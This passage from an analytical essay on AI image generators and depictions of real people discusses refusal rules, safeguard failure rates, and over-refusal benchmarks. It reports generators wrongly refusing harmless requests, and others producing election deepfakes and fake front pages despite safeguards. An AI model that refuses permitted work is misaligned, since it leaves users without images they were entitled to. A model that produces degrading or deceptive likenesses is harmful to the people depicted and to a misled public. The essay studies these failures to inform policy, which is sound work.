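Mockery can still harm its target. Keren-Paz cites a study in which participants thought worse of the person criticised after satire than after direct criticism. The combined rule allows satire of politicians despite this loss of reputation, because a rule that blocked effective satire would protect only ineffective satire.

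#### The weeping ex-partner

The picture degrades the ex-partner because the user has invented her submission. He wants to see her beg him, and perhaps to send her the result. She is a private person, the picture comments on nothing of public concern, and labeling it as fake would only confirm that he had to invent the scene. Tears aren't degrading in themselves, so a picture of a friend crying with laughter or at a wedding should cause no difficulty.

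The answer becomes doubtful if he only uploads her photograph and types "make her cry". Without the begging, or any sign of who she is to him, the request could come from a film student. It would be reasonable to ask what the picture is for, although he may lie. Some people would refuse every picture that shows a private person in distress, which has the advantage of not requiring a guess about her relationship to the user.

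#### The arrest photograph

An arrest photograph is plain, badly lit and easy to fake, and it carries a factual accusation. If people know that the photograph is fake, the accusation disappears, as with the captioned photograph in *Byrd*. But a notice at the bottom is easy to crop out.

The generator could instead write "parody" on the board that the prisoner holds, or across the height chart behind the head, where removing it would take some effort. That may be enough for some celebrities, but if the police are investigating an actor, people will be more likely to believe the photograph and may not look closely at the board, so refusal is safer. Others would refuse every fake arrest photograph, since the format exists to record that an arrest took place.

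#### The sexual caricature

The sources disagree more about the caricature of the president than about any other request. Under the combined rule, a model may draw it because a drawing doesn't resemble footage. Meta's ban also covers drawings, and the German judges who prohibited the cartoons of Strauss as a pig would presumably object. Keren-Paz uses a cartoon of a naked president as an example of an image viewers know is fake, and his provisional case for liability over sexual fakes of that kind extends to drawings.

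Keren-Paz's view also raises the question of whether the president's sex should matter. He argues that people disproportionately use sexual pictures to humiliate women in politics and drive them out, and that the pictures hurt women more because of a double standard about sex. Kirkpatrick accepts that this affects how serious the wrong is, but thinks a secret pornographic deepfake would also wrong a rich, white, heterosexual man. The combined rule follows Kirkpatrick for realistic pictures, so it makes no exception for men. For drawings, a company worried about the pattern Keren-Paz describes could refuse sexual caricatures of all politicians and lose a fairly small part of political satire.

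#### The fight between film stars

In February 2026, a short video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting and talking about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, drew wide attention. Rothman notes that it was made with Seedance 2.0, a video model from TikTok's owner. Fighting doesn't degrade actors who often do it on screen, so the combined rule permits such a video if it is labeled. The dialogue needs more care, because a line implying that either man took part in a crime could amount to an accusation even in an invented scene.

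Rothman also points out that viewers who know a video is fake may still think the stars approved it. A label saying "AI-generated" wouldn't correct that belief, but one saying "made without the actors' permission" would. Many actors would say that neither label addresses their real objection, which is that the video does their job and they aren't paid. That interest is in their performances rather than their dignity, and a company might refuse the request to protect it.

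#### The embrace and the factory owner

The embrace has a real precedent. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign attacked Donald Trump using apparently fake images of Trump with Anthony Fauci, a government scientist who became unpopular with many Republicans during the Covid pandemic. Goodyear mentions one in which Trump hugs and kisses Fauci. Trump's relations with Fauci were a proper subject for a campaign, and an embrace isn't degrading. But viewers can't tell from such a picture that the embrace never happened. With a notice inside the frame, the campaign can still make its argument and loses only the advantage it would have gained from viewers who thought the photograph was genuine.

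The factory owner is much harder because the answer depends on facts outside the request. If newspapers have covered the pollution and he has defended the plant in public, he resembles a limited-purpose public figure, and the picture is commentary on his part in the dispute. If the user is a neighbour with a grudge and nobody has tested the water, the user is humiliating a private man and accusing him of something he may not have done. If the picture is labelled "satire", viewers will know that he didn't drink from the river, but not whether he polluted it. A model that finds no public record of the controversy should offer a drawing, which still repeats the accusation but doesn't look like footage of him on his knees.

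### Harms that the questions miss

Rothman's classification of deepfake harms is an independent check on the combined rule because it sorts them by who suffers: the person depicted, the public, or people connected with the person. The question about degradation matches her point that humiliation can injure someone even if nobody is deceived, though she adds that the scale of the harm may differ. The question about belief covers most of her harms to the public, which include altered elections, misled customers and false evidence in court.

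The rule gives weaker protection against two other injuries on her list. One is loss of control over one's likeness, which Rothman treats as a harm to self-determination. The colleague on the mountaintop suffers this harm, but the combined rule still allows the picture. The other injury is economic. An actor can lose work to a labelled replica that treats him respectfully, and a record company that has invested in a singer can lose business in the same way. AI companies need a separate rule for such cases, perhaps one under which the model refuses to make advertisements and substitute performances unless the person depicted has agreed.

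The combined rule protects relatives only indirectly. Rothman counts as a harm the distress of a parent whose child appears in deepfake pornography, and of families who see a dead relative reanimated against their wishes. The rule prevents the parent's distress because it bars the picture for the child's own sake. When the person depicted is dead, the family's distress counts only as evidence that the picture is degrading.

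Some of the harm also occurs before anyone requests a picture. Once a public model can reproduce a person's face from her name, she depends on the company's rules to keep strangers from using her face. She may reasonably object to that dependence even if the model refuses every request for a degrading picture of her. No refusal rule can resolve her objection, because she objects to what the company put into the model, and refusal rules only govern its output.

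## Whether a model can apply the rule

An image service has a few seconds to apply the combined rule, working from a written prompt, sometimes a photograph, and the picture it has just made. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, according to OpenAI's system card, one model checks the request against the company's policies before the generator starts, and a second checks the inputs and the finished picture. These checks work well for some of the rule's six questions, but others depend on facts that no prompt or picture contains.

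### What the system can observe

A prompt doesn't always reveal whether the picture will show a real person. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for a broadcast on the news channel MSNBC. The prompt named no presenter, but the generator drew a real one, Nicolle Wallace.

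Uploaded photographs create the opposite problem, because the face may not belong to a real person. A novelist might upload an AI-made portrait of a character and ask to see him begging in the street. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of them couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. A service should therefore assume that a realistic face belongs to a real person, even though it will then refuse some harmless requests like the novelist's.

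Realism is easier to judge because it is a property of the picture, and the generator can change it.

A model has almost no way to tell whether the person depicted consented, and even genuine consent doesn't show how the material will be used later. One woman interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) had used an app with her boyfriend to make videos of the two of them kissing and hugging. After they separated and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband. She had agreed to the videos when they were made, so even a perfect consent check would have allowed them.

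A system can often detect nudity or a sexual pose, but other kinds of degradation depend on what the scene means. A man on his knees may be proposing, praying or grovelling, and a harmless-looking picture may humiliate someone because of a story only his colleagues know.

Whether people will believe a picture depends on who sees it and whether its label stays attached. OpenAI concedes in its Sora 2 system card that classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, can't easily detect some deceptive material because it depends so much on context. But a service can treat some formats as warning signs without knowing who will see the picture. Front pages, broadcast graphics and police photographs all exist to report or record events. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made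 fake front pages of real newspapers, with false claims about European leaders.

Judging whether a picture comments on public conduct requires current facts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives the generator's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, a year before its release. Without a search, the generator would have no information about a minister who took office in between. It can search the web, which should settle the question for most ministers, but a search will help less with the factory owner accused of polluting a river if the only record of the dispute is in a residents' Facebook group.

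### How often safeguards work

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. It reports that 1.09 per cent of these prompts led the stronger of its two new models to produce a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The rate was 0.52 per cent for sexual prompts and 1.64 per cent for the catch-all category that includes compromising depictions of real people.

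That comparison makes the leftover category look safer than it is. Three quarters of its prompts produced an acceptable picture anyway, compared with a tenth of the sexual prompts, so a much smaller share needed blocking. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture, the safeguards stopped about 99.4 per cent of the forbidden sexual pictures and 93.6 per cent of those in the leftover category. The share that got through was about eleven times as high in the leftover category. This fits the expectation that a system can recognise sexual content more easily than humiliation, but doesn't prove it, because the leftover category contains too many other things.

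OpenAI does not report how often Images 2.5 blocks harmless requests. The 2.4 per cent wrongful refusal rate that it reported for sexual videos in Sora 2 came from a test designed to defeat the safeguards, so ordinary users may have met fewer such refusals. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image lists policies against harassment and sexually explicit content, but it includes no rule on real people's likenesses and no rates for correct or wrongful refusals.

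Outside tests of image generators mostly measure deception. Chomnalez and Rubinson gave Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims that had recently spread online, and it illustrated all 30 on the first attempt, including nine that involved public figures. Midjourney, by contrast, blocked every request NewsGuard made in August 2024 for a picture of Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Neither generator distinguished acceptable pictures of politicians from unacceptable ones.

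The problem persisted in October 2026, when the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*). The same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator illustrated false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80 per cent of cases.

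OpenAI itself reported that 0.35 per cent of political prompts led to a forbidden picture. This figure is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because OpenAI counted pictures that an automated grader judged to break its policies, while NewsGuard counted pictures that supported a false claim. OpenAI could therefore enforce its policies almost perfectly and still do badly on NewsGuard's test if those policies allow some pictures that support false claims.

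### Refusing the harmless

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large benchmark of over-refusal by image generators. The benchmark contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories. The researchers ran the harmful prompts and a sample of the harmless ones through five systems. The table shows the percentage each system refused.

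| System | Privacy of individuals: harmless | Privacy of individuals: harmful | Sexual content: harmless | Sexual content: harmful | All categories: harmless | All categories: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 36.0 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| DALL·E 3, developers' version | 7.5 | 55.0 | 34.0 | 98.5 | 18.5 | 57.2 |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 88.0 | 93.0 | 36.5 | 100.0 | 51.7 | 76.3 |
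| FLUX1.1 Pro | 14.5 | 10.0 | 62.0 | 99.5 | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

In ChatGPT, DALL·E 3 refused harmless and harmful privacy prompts at almost the same rate, so it barely distinguished between them. The version for developers distinguished them much better but also let far more harmful requests through. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used similar filters for both versions but set them more strictly for the general public. FLUX checked only finished pictures, mainly for nudity and violence, and a picture of someone's medical file looks the same whether or not the person is real. FLUX did worse than chance at telling harmful privacy prompts from harmless ones.

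Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. But the researchers deliberately kept harmless prompts that another model often refused, so the refusal rates for these prompts are much higher than ordinary users would see. Companies have since replaced most of these systems. The privacy prompts also concern sensitive information, not humiliating pictures, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an image generator would wrongly refuse to depict a politician in a clown suit.

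### Do people agree about what is degrading?

In Boston University's survey, Americans of both main parties supported protecting people's voices and likenesses. People agree much less about whether particular pictures are harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people of different ages, sexes and ethnicities to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-made pictures, shown with their prompts. Each picture got at least 20 ratings, and some got 30 or more. Agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance, while three researchers reached 0.725 on the narrower question about Grok's conversations.

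The lower figure probably overstates the problem, because Rastogi and colleagues chose pictures on which earlier raters had disagreed. Most of the pictures also concerned violence, stereotypes or sex in general rather than the treatment of a particular person. The differences between groups were fairly small. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When raters judged how harmful *other* people would find the picture, the probability fell to 0.52. This is mildly encouraging for the "highly offensive" test, which depends on how a reasonable person in the subject's position would feel, not on how the person judging the picture feels.

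A company can't put every request before a panel, so it has to use models instead. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Google model, whose ratings had almost no correlation with people's (about 0.02). Telling the model which demographic group to represent raised the correlation to about 0.23. Current models are far more capable, but two studies of legal judgement suggest that greater capability won't remove every difference between models' judgements and people's.

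Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used language models to repeat three published experiments on ordinary people's legal intuitions. In one, a shop clerk lies to a customer about either the product or the reward points that come with it. People rated the customer's consent at 3.68 out of 7 when the lie was about the product and 4.72 when it was about the points. The models also rated consent higher when the lie was about the points, but their ratings were much lower, at 2.08 for the product and 2.42 for the points. Arbel speculates that safety training may be the cause. If the same tendency affects pictures, a model will underrate consent that most people would accept, and will refuse too often.

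In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models and about 250 people. Most of the models' answers fell within the range of people's answers but varied much less. Nearly every model answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. The models' answers also favoured governments and companies. For example, the median answer for how long a government may detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days among models and 10 days among people.

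A model that gives everyone the same answer is more predictable than the juries that worried Rehnquist, but it may be consistently wrong. A model that defers to governments could too readily classify ridicule of officials as unrelated to their public conduct. Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men than of women, and to those of white, older and more educated people. Because women are the main targets of sexual deepfakes, the gap between men and women is another reason to use a fixed rule for sexual pictures rather than have a model rate how offensive each one is.

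### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a service receives one million requests to depict real people, and 1 per cent of them are for highly offensive pictures. Its filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of the rest. Although both error rates seem low, the filter blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful requests and 29,700 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so only 24 per cent of its refusals are correct.

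The reason is that harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *w* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, the proportion of refusals that are correct is

*pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

The table applies this formula to the invented filter and four variations. The second row uses the rates OpenAI published for sexual content with a likeness in Sora 2.

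| Case (*p*, *c*, *w*) | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter (1%, 95%, 3%) | 9,500 | 500 | 29,700 | 24% |
| Sora 2's rates (1%, 98.4%, 2.4%) | 9,840 | 160 | 23,760 | 29% |
| Fewer harmful requests (0.1%, 95%, 3%) | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 3% |
| A surge of abuse (50%, 95%, 3%) | 475,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 97% |
| More lenient filter (1%, 80%, 0.5%) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,950 | 62% |

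The same filter can be mostly wrong in a normal week and almost always right during a surge like the one on X in the last days of 2025. A company that tunes its filter during a scandal will probably leave it too strict afterwards.

A filter can be worth using even if most of its refusals are wrong. The invented filter blocks about three harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, which is a good trade if the harmful pictures are sexual deepfakes of classmates and the harmless ones are birthday cards. The choice between the lenient filter and the strict one, though, depends on the additional pictures the strict one blocks. It stops 1,500 more harmful pictures and blocks 24,750 more harmless ones, or between 16 and 17 harmless pictures for each harmful one. Many people would still accept that ratio for sexual pictures. It seems far too high for pictures like a senator at a dog's bowl,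 since some of the blocked pictures would be the political satire that *Hustler* protects. A service should therefore set separate thresholds for sexual content and for other kinds of degradation.

### Deciding before anyone has published

Unlike a court, which rules after publication and hears both parties, an image service decides before publication and hears only from the user. The person depicted, who may have the most to lose, can't object or say that the picture is fine. One might conclude that companies should make what users ask for and leave any wrongs to the courts.

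The courts come too late for sexual pictures, because laws such as the Take It Down Act apply only once a picture exists and someone has found it, and by then it has usually circulated. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments across the European Union and found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, or one in 14 of the women and about one in 500 of the men. Members from countries with specific laws on deepfakes were no less exposed than others. More than a month after one prolific site was seized, Shultz still found 47 of its records through Google.

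Refusals can't stop the many people who now make these pictures with software on their own computers, where no company reviews the request. But a mainstream service can avoid adding to the supply. Like a court, it can also give a reason for each refusal and let users appeal to a person. Staff can't review every request at billions of pictures a week, but they may be able to review the refusals that users contest.

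The comparison with censorship is more troubling. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before anyone has heard it, and a refusal also stops speech at that point. A satirist refused by one model can usually use another, but this is less likely to work if a few companies make most of the tools and their models share the uniform taste that Patel and colleagues measured. A satirist refused by every major model can still draw the image by hand, but may lack the skill to do it well.

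*From Principles to Practices* (2024) reviews uses of the non-profit Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media. It criticises OpenAI's old block on pictures of public figures for stifling satire, and recommends that companies weigh a person's public status and power against the likely harm and explain how they do this. The combined rule follows the first recommendation by protecting comment on public conduct. An explanation would help users see whether a refusal reflects the policy or a mistake.

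### Borrowing from law that doesn't bind companies

This constitutional caution does not bind a company, which helps the combined rule in one respect. A company can refuse to make labelled sexual deepfakes without solving the constitutional problem that Sobel identified, because nobody is punishing the user.

A vague standard such as "outrageous" is still vague when a company applies it. Constitutional limits also apply if a government requires the refusals, as xAI argues in its case against Minnesota's law. A company that wants to refuse more than the law could require should make sure its refusals are voluntary.

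Tort law is also local, while a generator serves users almost everywhere. The Bangladeshi women overwhelmingly rejected the idea that deepfakes can be playful. "This can never be fun!" said one, who thought of deepfakes almost as a weapon. The women feared that someone would later use an innocent clip for harassment or revenge. An office worker in Ohio who wants to depict a colleague on a mountaintop would find their view absurd, and both may be right about the people around them.

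Regional policies are technically feasible. Cheng and colleagues showed that changing one instruction could produce a new set of test prompts for a stricter copyright policy. A company could do the same for likenesses and measure the effects before changing anything. Deciding whose region counts is difficult, because the user may be in London and the woman in the photograph in Dhaka.

Local norms should be allowed to increase the protection of private people, but not to restrict ridicule of the powerful. In some countries, officials would call any mockery of the president highly offensive, and some citizens would agree. A company that adopted that standard would help the government silence its critics.

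### Responses short of refusal

These errors matter less if the model doesn't have to refuse every request it flags. It could still fulfill many of the 29,700 harmless requests by making a drawing, adding a notice, or asking the user one question first.

A drawing can replace a photorealistic image when realism is the problem, as with a politician in a compromising but non-sexual scene. The service should offer the change openly and explain why, because a silent change can alter what the user meant, as when a satirist asks for a photorealistic image of a minister and receives a friendly cartoon. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts, the new versions kept the original meaning in 66 per cent of cases involving sexual content and 44 per cent of those involving illegal activities.

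When deception is the problem, the service needs a label that viewers can see. ChatGPT Images 2.5 adds a record of the picture's origin to the file and an invisible watermark called SynthID to the picture itself. These help platforms and investigators, who have software to read them, but not someone scrolling past a fake arrest photograph.

An honest user can answer a question about consent in a few seconds. The question should describe the picture, as in "Has she agreed to appear in a swimsuit advertisement?" Users can lie, but a false answer can be used against them later if the company can link the picture to their account. OpenAI kept search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, and many of the videos carried a moving watermark with their creator's name.

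Publishing a satirist's name could endanger them in a country that jails people for insulting its leaders, so it would be safer for the company to keep the record private and disclose it only when a court requires it. A user's promise still isn't enough for a sexual picture, because tracing a user who lied doesn't take the picture back.
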